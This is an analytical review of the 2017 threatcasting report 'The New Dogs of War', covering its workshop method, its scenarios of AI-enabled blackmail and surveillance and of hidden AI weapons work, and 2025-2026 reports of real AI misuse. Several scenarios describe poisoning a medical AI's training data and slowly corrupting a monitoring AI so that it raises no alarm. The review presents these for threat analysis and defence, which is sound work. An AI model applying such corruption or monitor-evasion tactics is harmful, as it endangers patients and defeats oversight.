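# The New Dogs of War: the 2017 threatcasting report on weaponized artificial intelligence

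## How the report and its scenarios were made

*The New Dogs of War* (2017), by Brian David Johnson, Natalie Vanatta, Alida Draudt and Julia Rose West, is a technical report about the harm that artificial intelligence might do to the United States by 2027. It came out of a partnership between Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab, which Johnson directed, and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, a military think tank for digital conflict. Vanatta, an Army major with a doctorate in applied mathematics, worked at the institute. The documentation page gives the date as 13 September 2017 and the length as 170 pages. The report proper takes up about the first quarter, and the rest is appendices containing the transcripts and filled-in forms behind it, with their spelling mistakes left in.

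The report uses "weaponized AI" broadly to mean AI used as a weapon, "intentionally or otherwise". This includes a medical program that harms patients because its makers trained it badly, as well as one that a criminal has hacked. The report discusses three threats (surveillance and coercion, hidden AI weapons factories, and the careless destabilization of national security) and lists actions for government, industry and others. Eight very short stories, called vignettes, appear throughout the body of the report. Each is based on a worksheet on which a small workshop group recorded the threat it had imagined.

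The report's method is threatcasting, in which people from different backgrounds imagine a threat about ten years ahead as a story, then work backward to what could prevent it or limit the harm. According to *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (Johnson and Vanatta, 2017), the method dates from 2007 and adapts a technique that Johnson had used to imagine what people would want from future products. The trade publication Datamation describes Johnson as a former Intel fellow and threatcasting as a derivative of the Delphi method, in which organizers question experts over several rounds and share the answers with them.

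### The two workshops

In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute held a workshop at West Point on the weaponization of data and its effect on supply chains. The resulting report, *A Widening Attack Plain*, set the pattern for *The New Dogs of War*. In its best-known scenario, hacked refrigerators order so much milk that automated shippers delay less urgent cargo, including repair parts for a port's radiation detector. Attackers then bring a dirty bomb through the port undetected. The networking company Cisco turned the scenario into a comic, *Two Days After Tuesday*, for a meeting with executives from Citi, GE, Intel and the freight company DB Schenker.

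The second workshop addressed AI directly. Over two days in May 2017 at Arizona State University, 47 participants produced 22 threat futures, each an imagined threat built around a named person in a particular place. Participants included people from the Secret Service, several Army commands, Lockheed Martin, small technology firms and universities, along with West Point cadets. Most were there because they might one day have to deal with such threats. The organizers added a few trained futurists and young people as outliers.

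### From expert talks to three threats

The first phase produced raw material from six recorded talks. The speakers were Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist; Sam Harris, a writer who fears that AI will escape human control; David Gioe, a historian and former CIA officer; Paul Thomas, a retired chief economist of Intel; Andre LeBlanc, who runs an AI company; and Vanatta herself. Some of the talks were first given elsewhere. Harris's was a TED talk, and Bell's was plainly a conference speech, since she opens by remarking on the previous speaker.

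Each group took notes on one assigned talk, recording the main points, what each might imply for the future, whether that was good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. The organizers then combined the notes into one numbered list of statements, called data points, for each speaker. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson 2018), a technical note in a defense modeling journal, gives the length of each list, from 10 points for Gioe to 20 for Vanatta, with 90 in all. Nobody seems to have removed duplicates, since the claim that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence appears in three of the fifteen points from Harris's talk. A die roll is therefore more likely to select an idea that several groups wrote down.

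In the second phase, each group rolled a 20-sided die to draw one data point from each speaker's list. The six statements set the conditions of the future the group imagined. Different groups could draw the same statement, and on the first day five groups drew Bell's remark that humans have long told stories about bringing things to life. Johnson and colleagues used dice because, they write, people left to choose pick "easy" data points that fit what they already expect. The form's instructions are to choose quickly and not to fear contradictions.

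The group then had fifteen minutes to invent a person with a family, a home and a threat to face. It spent the next ten answering two questions about how that person encounters the threat, such as what she sees first and what she understands only later. It spent another ten on the adversary's side, considering what obstacles the attack would face, what technology it would need, who might help and how anyone would make money from it. Moderators went from table to table and challenged whatever seemed implausible.

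The ten-year horizon is deliberate too. Vanatta and Johnson argue that most administrations, bosses and current projects will be gone in ten years, so participants stop defending the present. They also argue that the world will still be recognizable enough to keep the story from becoming pure science fiction. The horizon falls between the period that operational forces plan for and the later period that the Army's training and doctrine command studies.

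The third phase is backcasting, reasoning backward from the imagined future to the steps that would prevent it or prepare for it. The technique is older than threatcasting, and planners first used it to work back from futures they wanted. Here the groups worked back from futures they feared, and filled in three kinds of entry:

- A gate is something defenders control and can use to disrupt the threat, limit it or recover from it.
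- A flag is a development outside their control which signals that the imagined future is approaching.
- A milestone is an action for the first four years (2018 to 2022) or the next four (2022 to 2026).

Groups went through the second and third phases once each day, spending one to two hours on each pass. On the second day, a roll of the die also determined whether the adversary was a criminal organization or a state. Vanatta and Johnson say three or four passes are usual, and the worksheets show some haste. Group 12, whose first-day story became a vignette, left its flags and milestones blank.

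In the last phase, four researchers from the lab spent 30 days reading the worksheets independently, so that no strong personality could influence the others. They then met for one day, debated how to group their findings, and settled on the three threats. Over the next 60 days they did further research, expanded the recommended actions and wrote the vignettes.

### A worked example: "Hacked Doctor"

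Group 93's worksheet from the first day, "Hacked Doctor", became the vignette "Trust Fall". The table lists the group's six draws alongside any trace of them in the finished worksheet.

| Speaker | Data point drawn | Trace in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | Humans have long told myths about bringing things to life | None |
| Harris | The race to build the first superintelligent AI is unregulated | None |
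| Gioe | People with security clearances are at growing risk | Faint: the adversary targets an individual, but one with no stated clearance |
| Thomas | Gains against other players lead to coalitions | None |
| LeBlanc | AI will equal one human's intelligence by 2035 and exceed everyone's by 2045 | Background: the AI is good enough to rely on |
| Vanatta | Governments may find secret operations harder in 2027 | Faint: the adversary works slowly to stay hidden |

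The person is Lei, a married 37-year-old doctor in Taipei. She cannot keep up with medical progress, so she relies on an AI to tell her about the latest techniques. Someone hacks the AI, and she begins to suspect this when it gives advice that conflicts with her training, such as suggesting a drug to which a patient may be allergic. The group suggested that the hacker might want money, to ruin her reputation, or to use her to harm a third person. It also imagined lawyers hacking doctors' AIs to create malpractice cases.

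The adversary's side is the most carefully developed part of the sheet. The attacker gradually corrupts the data the AI learns from and keeps each false suggestion believable. A dark web service sells access to particular people's AIs. Analysts study the people around a target, work out whose AIs they can influence, and plan how to use them.

The group proposed four gates against this: an AI that monitors the output of other AIs for suspicious shifts in behavior, backups that can restore a system to its last clean state, firewalls and multi-factor authentication for AIs, and (with a question mark) blockchain as a way to establish what to trust. The form includes a question about who is responsible for each gate, but Group 93 named nobody.

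Only two of its five flags fit the method's definition of a flag, which is a sign that the feared future is coming. These two warn of growing dependence on AI, as malpractice insurance becomes hard to get without a certified AI and some professions come to treat AI as compulsory. The other three are a lie detector for AIs, AIs that develop a conscience and reject bad data, and better tools for programming secure AIs. All three would make the attack harder, so they point to a way of avoiding that future.

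The milestones for 2018 to 2022 were new programming languages for AI, strong authentication of updates, research into the problem, and training to help users notice inconsistencies. The milestones for 2022 to 2026 were a "guardian AI" to watch over a person's other AIs and a public conversation about where the risks of AI exceed the benefits.

"Trust Fall" keeps the doctor, the country, her reliance on a medical AI and the moment when her training contradicts it. The story gives Lei a surname, Lin, and a childhood spent worrying about the stray cats of Taipei. It moves her practice to poor villages in rural Taiwan, where she has a better reason to rely on a machine because she has no staff and little money. It also replaces the allergy with a young mother's stomach complaint, for which the AI recommends an unexpected drug. Lei overrules the AI for the first time in two years and goes home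 wondering whether it has been wrong before, and who might be behind it.

Only that last question still refers to the hack. The vignette omits the attacker's methods and motives, along with the gates, flags and milestones. A reader who has only the vignette cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary error, and the two call for different remedies. Restoring a clean backup would fix an AI that someone had corrupted, but not one that was wrong from the start.

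Gioe's talk about spying seems to have shaped "Hacked Doctor" more than the group's six dice rolls did. Fifteen groups took notes on the talks, but the first day's worksheets include sheets from Groups 93, 213 and 67 and none from Groups 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 or 13. Group 93, which wrote the story, was therefore probably Groups 9 and 3 combined, and both had taken notes on Gioe's talk. In it, he described how case officers identify, assess, develop, recruit and handle their agents. The adversary in "Hacked Doctor" does much the same with AIs, and the proposed lie detector would apply the techniques of human intelligence to machines.

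### Does the method do what its authors say?

The dice are the main guard against groups writing the future they already had in mind, so it matters whether groups used them properly. Nine of the twelve worksheets from the first day have one data point from each speaker. Group 15 put one of Bell's points in Harris's slot. Group 14 took all six points from Bell's list, and Group 5 took all six from LeBlanc's.

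Group 14 may have misread the form and rolled six times on one list. Group 5 is harder to excuse, because all five points it had earlier noted from LeBlanc's talk are among its six "draws". Six fair rolls on LeBlanc's eleven-point list would include all five about once in 290 attempts. The group's story is about a teenager who fears that AI will make his college degree worthless, and the first of its notes says that degrees will not keep pace with knowledge. The dice are meant to prevent this kind of match between a group's opinions and the future it imagines.

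The dice could have helped even when the draws left no trace, because an odd prompt may shake people out of a habit without appearing in what they write. That effect would be hard to see in a worksheet. Detecting it would take a comparison with groups that chose freely, and Vanatta and Johnson's note describes none.

Vanatta and Johnson report that more than ten of the stories were variations on surveillance and coercion. This agreement is weak evidence about 2027, because every group had just heard the same six talks. One talk was by a co-author of the report, and Gioe's dealt at length with personal data and the recruitment of spies. The researchers also chose the three "most interesting" threats, which are not necessarily the most likely or the worst.

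Thomas warned in his workshop talk that a search for threats may leave too little attention for opportunities, and that people sometimes give up a larger gain to avoid a risk. Group 10 wrote, "We are limiting our sample set due to focusing on the negative", and proposed "opportunity casting" events as a remedy. Dice rolls then assigned some version of this objection to four groups on the first day. All four still wrote about a threat because the form required one.

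Johnson and Vanatta partly answer this by saying that backcasting keeps the exercise from ending in gloom, since each group must say what to do. But backcasting doesn't fix the sampling problem. A group that never imagines what medical AI could do for a village without doctors cannot weigh that benefit against the danger of a hack. A method for finding threats can hardly be blamed for finding them, but it would be a mistake to read the results as a balanced picture of AI.

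The report also does not attach probabilities to its futures. *Thinking Like a Futurist* (Brown, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on threatcasting, opposes on principle forecasts that give a date and a percentage of confidence. Vanatta and Johnson likewise say that no single future is the correct one and that all of them are relevant. They cite Robert Gates, who said as secretary of defense that the United States had not once since Vietnam correctly predicted where it would fight next. That record is a good reason to be humble about probabilities but a weaker reason to omit them, because Vanatta and Johnson also want the military to budget for several plausible futures, and budgeting requires giving some of them more weight than others. A 2024 futures report from the Army War College does give numerical likelihoods.

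Vanatta and Johnson suggest checking the method afterward by asking whether a flag appeared when the group expected it and whether a gate had the intended effect. They also suggest software that would search the internet for flags. These checks are sensible but would be hard to do with the 2017 worksheets. Group 93's flags have no dates, and it is unclear what would count as an AI with a conscience. The insurance flag is much easier to check, because someone could look at insurers' terms.

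In their 2017 article, the two authors doubted that a threatcasting session held in 1935 could have imagined the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they conceded that the method cannot anticipate what nobody can imagine. Their 2018 note repeats the doubt but adds, without argument, that threatcasting could have come closer than most methods to predicting the bombing of Hiroshima.

The literature on threatcasting comes largely from people close to the method, so outside scrutiny would help. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, describes the whole field as young and heavily reliant on practitioners. Brown's dissertation is detailed and often candid, but Johnson sat on the committee that approved it. The committee's chair, Andrew Maynard, is on the 2017 participant list, as is a Jason Brown of the US Army. The dissertation also starts from the premise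 that threatcasting works.

Brown identifies a "Phase Zero" that the four-phase account omits, the choice of topic, research question, experts and participants. The experts and participants generate all the data, and Brown accepts that their selection is subjective and arguably not random. The dissertation cites Cisco's use of the refrigerator story and the lab's continuing work with the Army, the FBI and the Secret Service as evidence of the method's value, but these are evidence of demand. So is Johnson and Vanatta's figure from the Cisco meeting, where four of five proposed concepts won funding on the spot. Brown calls a project successful when its recommendations are feasible and meet the aims set at the start, so a report can succeed by this standard whether or not its threats were ever real.

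## Four scenarios of surveillance and coercion

Johnson and colleagues take the title *The New Dogs of War* from a threat in which an AI combines a person's social media activity, medical files, location data, public records and security camera footage into one profile. An adversary searches the profile for damaging information and uses it to coerce the person, who then works as the adversary's agent inside an organization that still trusts them.

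Johnson and colleagues grant that surveillance and coercion are old, but think AI makes them faster and extends their reach. An adversary who once had to choose a target and then look for a weakness can now search through all of a bank's employees and their families and approach whoever looks easiest to pressure. The adversary can also search the bank's machines and procedures, and use a coerced employee to help hide the traces.

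The title comes from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. Mark Antony, alone with Caesar's body, imagines Caesar's spirit crying "Havoc" and letting slip the dogs of war. "Havoc" was a military order allowing soldiers to pillage and keep what they took. Johnson and colleagues read the dogs as a metaphor for the collapse of law and order, and they expect AI to bring a modern version by forcing people to betray trust, break laws and compromise national security. (The speech is in the third of five acts, not at the end of the play as they say.) The image suits the stories poorly because pillage is obvious to everyone and the attackers in these stories mostly hope to go unnoticed.

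### "Mid-level" AI weapons

Johnson and colleagues also argue that scholars had overlooked AI tools for watching and pressuring people. In 2017, they write, the debate about dangerous AI was mostly about machines that surpass human intelligence, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about, and lethal autonomous weapons, which could kill without a human decision. They place surveillance and coercion tools just below these and call them "mid-level" AI weapons. They thought these tools were simpler and much more feasible, and feared that criminals and states would adopt them while academics looked elsewhere, much as the Islamic State had adopted Twitter.

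*The New Dogs of War* bases its claim of neglect on a review of academic publications, but does not say which journals were searched or what counted as relevant. Miles Brundage, an Oxford researcher, also said there had been "a gap in the literature" on malicious use, according to ITPro's *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences*. He was discussing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on digital, physical and political security that C4ISRNET's *The terrifying future of malicious artificial intelligence* covered in February 2018, five months after *The New Dogs of War*. So the gap was probably real, though it began to close within months and was never complete. Johnson and colleagues quote a 2016 article by Edward Moore Geist, who argued that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage their own targets.

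Johnson and colleagues point to research on tracking epidemics and on monitoring social networks for terrorist activity to show that such weapons were "nearly possible". This research is fair evidence that software could search many kinds of records for a pattern, but little evidence that a threat based on the results would work. In most cases they expected a human to make the threat, but they also imagined an AI, modeled on ransomware, that would do everything alone and demand an act of sabotage instead of money.

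Four of the report's vignettes are about watching, steering or blackmailing people, though the report does not assign its vignettes to particular threats. Three of the four come from the workshop's second day.

### "The Edge of Nothing"

A man with a lion tattoo on his neck stops Harriet Downs on her train to London and shows her a video of herself. She programs trading bots at Goldman Sachs, has a husband and two children, and once made a drunken mistake. The man wants her to insert code that will make the bots sell millions of shares, so that his friends can profit from the fall in prices. The story ends before she decides.

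The scenario is based on "1984 in 2027", a worksheet by Group 93, which had written "Hacked Doctor" the day before. A die roll assigned the group a criminal adversary, and it chose a Russian gang. On the second day each group also had a "wild card", an extra condition for its future. Group 93's was that most people do their computing through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. In the worksheet, Harriet's own glasses record her affair, and the gang steals the footage from Apple's servers. The gang's AI has used social media to find out where she works, and phone and camera data to track her. People still make the demand, and Harriet still has to install the code. As in "Hacked Doctor", the group also imagined a business behind the attack. It would manipulate a stock on request by finding the employee with the right access and the best way to pressure her.

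The bank also has an AI, which estimates how exposed each employee is to blackmail. It has detected from city cameras that Harriet spends time with a colleague outside work. In the version the group hoped for, the AI puts her risk at 83%, and the bank freezes her access and offers help. The group feared a version in which the bank's team reaches her just after she inserts the code.

The vignette replaces the affair with one bad night and the glasses with a man on a train. It also presents the watching AIs more hopefully, since they might still save her. It leaves out the group's long worry about them. The bank's AI would work better with private email, card payments and video from employees' glasses, much the same material the gang wanted. The group never settled this. Its gates include a system for tracking individuals across public cameras and wireless hotspots, its flags include the spread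 of those cameras, and its milestones include making people's devices harder to track.

### "The Automatic Spy"

In one scenario, anti-technology activists have proof that Rahul, an Air Force officer, misrepresented his medical history. He could lose his clearance, career and pension over it. The activists want him to delete their records from government systems. He makes up his mind and walks back to his workstation, apparently to delete the records.

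In Group 8's worksheet, the target is Major Rahul White, who is on exchange at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The group's wild card was a government so interconnected that constitutional privacy protections become impossible. A single linked system holds White's financial, travel and medical records. The activists' AI searches it and finds signs that he altered his record to hide an emotional disorder. The activists spend weeks building a relationship with him before using what they know to pressure him. White already changes records to support secret operations, so one more change would presumably attract little attention. Once the activists have vanished from the system, they plan to bomb international fiber-optic stations.

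The vignette, where the activists seem "almost noble", leaves out the bombs and the AI that found the secret. Its only AI links the government's own systems, which the activists fear, and nothing explains how the activists got the file. Someone who read only the vignette could take it for ordinary blackmail.

The weeks of relationship-building in Group 8's scenario address an objection raised at the workshop. Gioe, the former CIA officer, told participants that anyone with a security clearance should expect a hostile service to obtain personal data about them. Hackers had stolen his own clearance form from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015. But he added that knowing a great deal about someone does not by itself let a service recruit or pressure them, and that exploiting the information "isn't as easy as it sounds". Johnson and colleagues go almost directly from finding the secret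 to controlling the person, while Group 8 has humans build a relationship with the person first.

One worksheet from the first day avoids Gioe's objection. In it, a foreign service uses AI to pick out a customs inspector at the port of New York and New Jersey. It then falsifies a drug test or his timesheets so that his employer takes him off duty and dangerous cargo goes through uninspected. The plan works without the inspector's agreement or a guilty secret to hold over him. This is arguably a more worrying use of linked records than blackmail, but unfortunately no vignette used it.

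Group 8's scenario is stronger than its three flags, which are all opinions: opposition to big technology in government, religious beliefs that conflict with technology, and ideologies opposed to technological progress. Hardly anyone who holds these views will blackmail an officer, so these views would be poor warning signs. Watching for them would also require the kind of monitoring that the activists object to.

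### "Little Sister Lost"

Ba Wei and her younger sister Ju come from China to study engineering in Portland, Oregon. Ju withdraws from the family and takes her own life. After Ba makes American friends, her phone begins deleting texts and disabling contacts. She discovers that a Chinese state program is manipulating her and that her parents are helping it. She wonders whether the program also drove Ju to suicide.

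"Let's Dance", the worksheet by Group 12, is about Ba, a computer science student from a family of senior state officials. The Chinese government's AI monitors the family, predicts what Ba will do and nudges her back toward approved behavior. She sees advertisements and programs that match nationalist norms but not her own interests, and she works out why during a class project on mass monitoring. Her parents' role is unclear in the worksheet. They receive information from the AI and act on it, but they also sense that some larger force is watching the whole family, so they may be victims as much as accomplices.

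The changes replace an AI that tries to persuade people through its choice of advertisements with one that isolates someone by deleting a friend's messages. The suicide suggests that such a program could kill, which nothing in the worksheet supports. A footnote to the vignette links to a talk about surveillance with "Little Sister" in its title, which may be where the idea of a sister came from.

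Neither version involves blackmail. Nobody threatens Ba with a secret or wants her to do a particular job, and her parents are the ones who become agents, apparently out of loyalty. The worksheet also has little on defense, even apart from the flags and milestones the group left blank. Its three gates are the skills, knowledge and tools to resist a state's AI, and "hacktivists" and Ba herself are responsible for them. The group did name some obstacles for the Chinese government, which would need access to internet companies and enough diplomatic influence to get other states to ignore its actions. A defender could have turned either obstacle into a gate.

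### "Old Dogs. New Tricks."

In one scenario, Major Don Moore works at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, and American forces are thirteen days from an operation in the Middle East. Small inconsistencies in the supply system lead him to an AI that reports every movement to Russia, and he later learns that it has been watching for ten years. Raising the alarm would throw the system into chaos just before the operation, which may be what Russia wants.

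Group 1 called its worksheet "The Perfect Red Team". A red team plays the enemy in an exercise, and here Russia builds an AI that plays the United States. The group's wild card was that AI can control supply chains. Russia has put a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, into the AI that runs the US military's supplies. The worm records where people and equipment go in peacetime, and a second AI learns from these records how American commanders make decisions. The group thought Russia might eventually model individual leaders and predict their responses in a war. The vignette omits this idea, which is the most original in the four worksheets.

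The vignette also leaves out the clue given in the worksheet, where orders for oral rehydration salts in the Pacific quadruple after spoiled ration packs with the wrong expiration dates make people ill. Don, who oversees the supply chain's auditors, knows that the packs usually last ten years. But the group also noted that someone had extended the dates by four years without telling anyone, so it is not clear that the AI caused the problem that led to its discovery.

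Russia's two aims in the plot also conflict. It wants to keep collecting information, but it wants to shake American trust in the AI so that the Pentagon returns to human control at a bad moment. Discovery of the compromise would help the second aim but hurt the first. The dates are odd too, because Don finds in 2027 that Russia compromised the AI more than ten years earlier, yet the group's milestones put the move to AI control between 2018 and 2022.

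### Slow attacks and human detectives

After reading all the worksheets, the lab noticed that many adversaries worked slowly and that humans nearly always discovered them. The table shows whether the four worksheets discussed here fit each pattern.

| Vignette | How long the attack takes | Who notices | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Edge of Nothing" | At least a couple of weeks | The bank's AI, just too late | Harriet's time with a colleague |
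| "The Automatic Spy" | Weeks | Nobody | Nothing |
| "Little Sister Lost" | Not stated | Ba Wei | Advertisements that do not suit her |
| "Old Dogs. New Tricks." | More than ten years | Major Don | Orders for rehydration salts |

Johnson and colleagues call the slow approach "the long game". No group imagined a quick "data grenade" attack, and Johnson and colleagues ask whether sensors everywhere might make such attacks impossible by 2027. The workshop may have produced much of this pattern, because Vanatta's talk asked participants to think about how an adversary would prepare and whether it could stay hidden. Quick attacks still worked in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who needed only hours to get from first access to bulk data theft at a software company.

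The recurring human heroes led the lab to ask why an advanced AI could not detect an attack beforehand if a person can work out what happened afterward. Part of the answer is that Don has sick people and spoiled food to explain, while before the attack does any harm there may be only a few odd entries among millions.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that a bank has 10,000 employees and that blackmailers are working on ten of them. An AI that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms. Only about one in twelve flagged employees is then a real target, and the bank has to question the others about their private lives too.

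An adversary can also attack the detector. In another worksheet from the second day, about an offshore currency exchange, the attackers slowly corrupt the exchange's monitoring AI so that it raises no alarm while they empty the reserves. Johnson and colleagues ask how to protect such a system from corruption, but they do not answer.

The humans may succeed partly because of the form, since a group that has to say how its person encounters the threat will tend to write a story in which somebody discovers it. The scenarios therefore don't show that people are better than machines at finding hidden attacks.

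### AI in extortion and surveillance, 2025 and 2026

AI companies now publish accounts of how people misuse their models. These accounts cover only what the companies catch on their own systems, and Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, not typical. The accounts are still a much better guide to what attackers do than a worksheet is.

The closest case to Harriet's blackmail is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). One criminal used the company's model, Claude, in a data extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude analyzed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote threats tailored to each victim. It also suggested ways to profit from the stolen data, such as extorting individual donors. This is roughly how Johnson and colleagues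 expected AI to be used, to search a mass of records for whatever would hurt most. But the criminal wanted money, whereas Harriet's blackmailers demanded that she sabotage her employer.

The share of the work that AI does has probably changed since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found attackers adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it. A year later, Anthropic reported that in most of its cyber cases AI carried out the operation directly or coordinated it, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen material. The two companies see different users, so this is only rough evidence of a trend.

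Adversaries who want someone inside an organization have also found alternatives to blackmail. Anthropic describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies in order to earn money for the regime. They seemed unable to do basic technical work without Claude. No group in the four worksheets imagined that an adversary might use AI to pass off its own operative as an employee instead of coercing an existing one.

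Flattery and pay are another route. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, used to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts. Written in the name of a supposed consulting firm in Hong Kong, the emails praised the recipient's experience and offered well-paid work. OpenAI thought they resembled an approach by a foreign intelligence service. It could not tell whether anyone had sent them, and it found no sign of a reply. The drafts asked recipients to move quickly to a video call, so a person would still have had to win them over, much as Gioe said.

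Major Don's discovery partly resembles a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, with a particular interest in military drones and their suppliers. When security software recognized the group's tools, the group's AI agents rebuilt them. The Russian group used AI for its own work, whereas the spies in Group 1's scenario corrupted an AI that their victim relied on.

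The best evidence on the coercion of dissidents abroad comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its user edited status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and overseas. The reports described a system with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate people. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics. According to Taiwan News, the user also described hostile flyers near critics' homes. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

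The operation OpenAI describes has a similar aim to the one in "Let's Dance", but its method is very different. Group 12 imagined one extremely capable AI that steered a student so gently that she barely noticed. The real operation employs a great many people, and much of what they do works only if the victim notices and is afraid.

Other governments have needed fewer people. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile phone data. This is closer to the mass surveillance with "minimal effort" that Johnson and colleagues warned of, although they had a foreign adversary in mind and this system collects data inside Mali.

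## Three scenarios of hidden weapons work, faulty medical AI and lost jobs

The second threat in *The New Dogs of War* is that nobody will be able to find AI weapons factories. Johnson and colleagues argue that ordinary weapons factories leave physical traces. A nuclear program needs plutonium, centrifuges and physicists, and an adversary that gathers all of these reveals what it is doing. An AI weapons factory would need few raw materials and could spread its work over many sites. It would also look much like a video game studio or a financial trading company, so inspectors would have no list of signs to check. They might accuse harmless entrepreneurs while a hostile state hid its weapons work behind ordinary research.

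The contrast with nuclear weapons is too sharp, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. The machines alone don't show which, so inspectors have to go inside and measure the uranium.

### "The AI Weapons Factory"

In one vignette, Ahmed is president of a university in a small, wealthy, energy-rich country whose government wants weapons but has nobody who can build them. His old college friend Gill Dougherty, an American tech millionaire, wants to build an AI that would manage the world's energy and end climate change, but can't get support at home. Ahmed makes him an offer, and Gill moves his researchers to Ahmed's country. They think they are saving the world, but they are building an AI weapons factory that could be used to invade every country in the region.

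The worksheet behind it, "Revenge of the Luddites - Yub Nub", came from Group 1214, apparently Groups 12 and 14 combined. Its hero, Gill Bates, has a smaller project, an AI that distributes electricity efficiently within a city. He arrives in 2024, attracted by tax breaks, and his team studies the electrical grids of neighboring states to help the AI learn. The government wants to control all the oil in the region, and by 2027 it has used the AI to direct a robot army, which attacks the parts of a neighbor's grid where the damage will spread furthest. Gill recognizes his work in the choice of targets and asks the United States for help.

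This explains much better how a peaceful AI could become a weapon. An AI that can identify the substations a city needs for power can also identify which ones to destroy. The vignette leaves out the robots and the grids, and doesn't explain how software for fighting climate change could carry out an invasion.

The worksheet also weakens the argument that AI weapons factories are invisible, because an intelligence agency could notice most of the preparations it describes before the first attack. The group noted that the government would need roboticists, its own AI researchers and a manufacturer willing to keep quiet, since building "tanks without seats" might raise alarms. Other clues would be the arrival of a famous billionaire and his staff, and their large collection of data on the neighbors' power stations.

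Some of the group's proposed defenses conflict. It wanted AI research to be an open, collective effort, but also wanted to stop Americans from doing research abroad that others could weaponize. Open research might have given the government much of what it needed without Gill. To apply the restriction, an official in 2024 would have had to recognize software for saving electricity as a potential weapon, which Gill himself did not. Backup systems for critical infrastructure are a more promising idea because they would reduce the damage no matter who built the AI.

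The group also proposed an army with no networked equipment for an AI to take over. Its troops would be "Equipped With Only Kinetic System," a name whose initials spell EWOKS, after the forest creatures who defeat a high-tech army in *Return of the Jedi*. The joke probably came from the group's wild card, a society of separatists who reject AI.

### What outsiders can see

The largest AI projects now leave many traces, although in 2017 it was reasonable to expect that AI development would leave few. For example, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public records to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Their study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, was written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth.

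Computer chips turn electricity into heat, so the two researchers counted the cooling units at each building. From the units' type and size, they worked out how much heat the building could shed, and so how much computing equipment it could hold. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, so the whole site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

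The same method helps distinguish AI from other computing. One part of the site has nearly identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that this part was unlikely to house powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power as the industry average.

The satellite images also give some warning. According to Epoch AI's directory page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. One sign that it was running was blurred colors on the cooling fans, which suggest that the fans were turning. The equipment and buildings now running cost an estimated $6.4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a factory that needs "minimal raw materials".

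Johnson and colleagues also thought that access to digital resources would not usually depend on trade between countries, but access to advanced chips does. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls. They estimate that the Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

But Horinger is an easy test because Huawei was not hiding it. Work began with an official ceremony, and a local government announced the completion of one building. Adding up a whole country's capacity is much harder. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing estimate, so it has a reason to stress the disagreement. Still, even the estimates for Horinger,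 a single site that satellites have photographed well, differ by a factor of four.

Computing capacity also reveals little about how it is used, since the cooling towers would look the same whether the chips were being used for climate research or to plan an invasion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information, and calls for something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers check who is buying.

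Checking what the chips are doing would take access to the site or to the people who work there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared AI work is what its developers say it is, and that nobody is using hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips. The paper describes six ways to do this:

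- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images only supplement these. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until substantial research has been done. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), power sensor readings for a whole data center are useless if other power-hungry computing shares the building, so the proposed remedy is to keep AI computing separate.

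Even good inspectors would find Gill's laboratory difficult to assess. They might well find that his AI was a program for managing electricity, as he had declared. The training data would be more revealing, because it would include every neighboring country's grid. A whistleblower program would have many potential informants with no loyalty to the plot, but they would first have to learn that the plot existed.

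The 2017 argument holds up best for small projects. Baker and colleagues deliberately cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. An AI that picks targets in an electrical grid might need far fewer chips. An adversary could also skip the expensive training by starting from a finished model. Everlyn and colleagues list GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among China's recent "open-weights" releases, which anyone can download and run. Adapting such a model takes much less computing than training one from scratch and leaves little visible to satellites.

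### Careless destabilization

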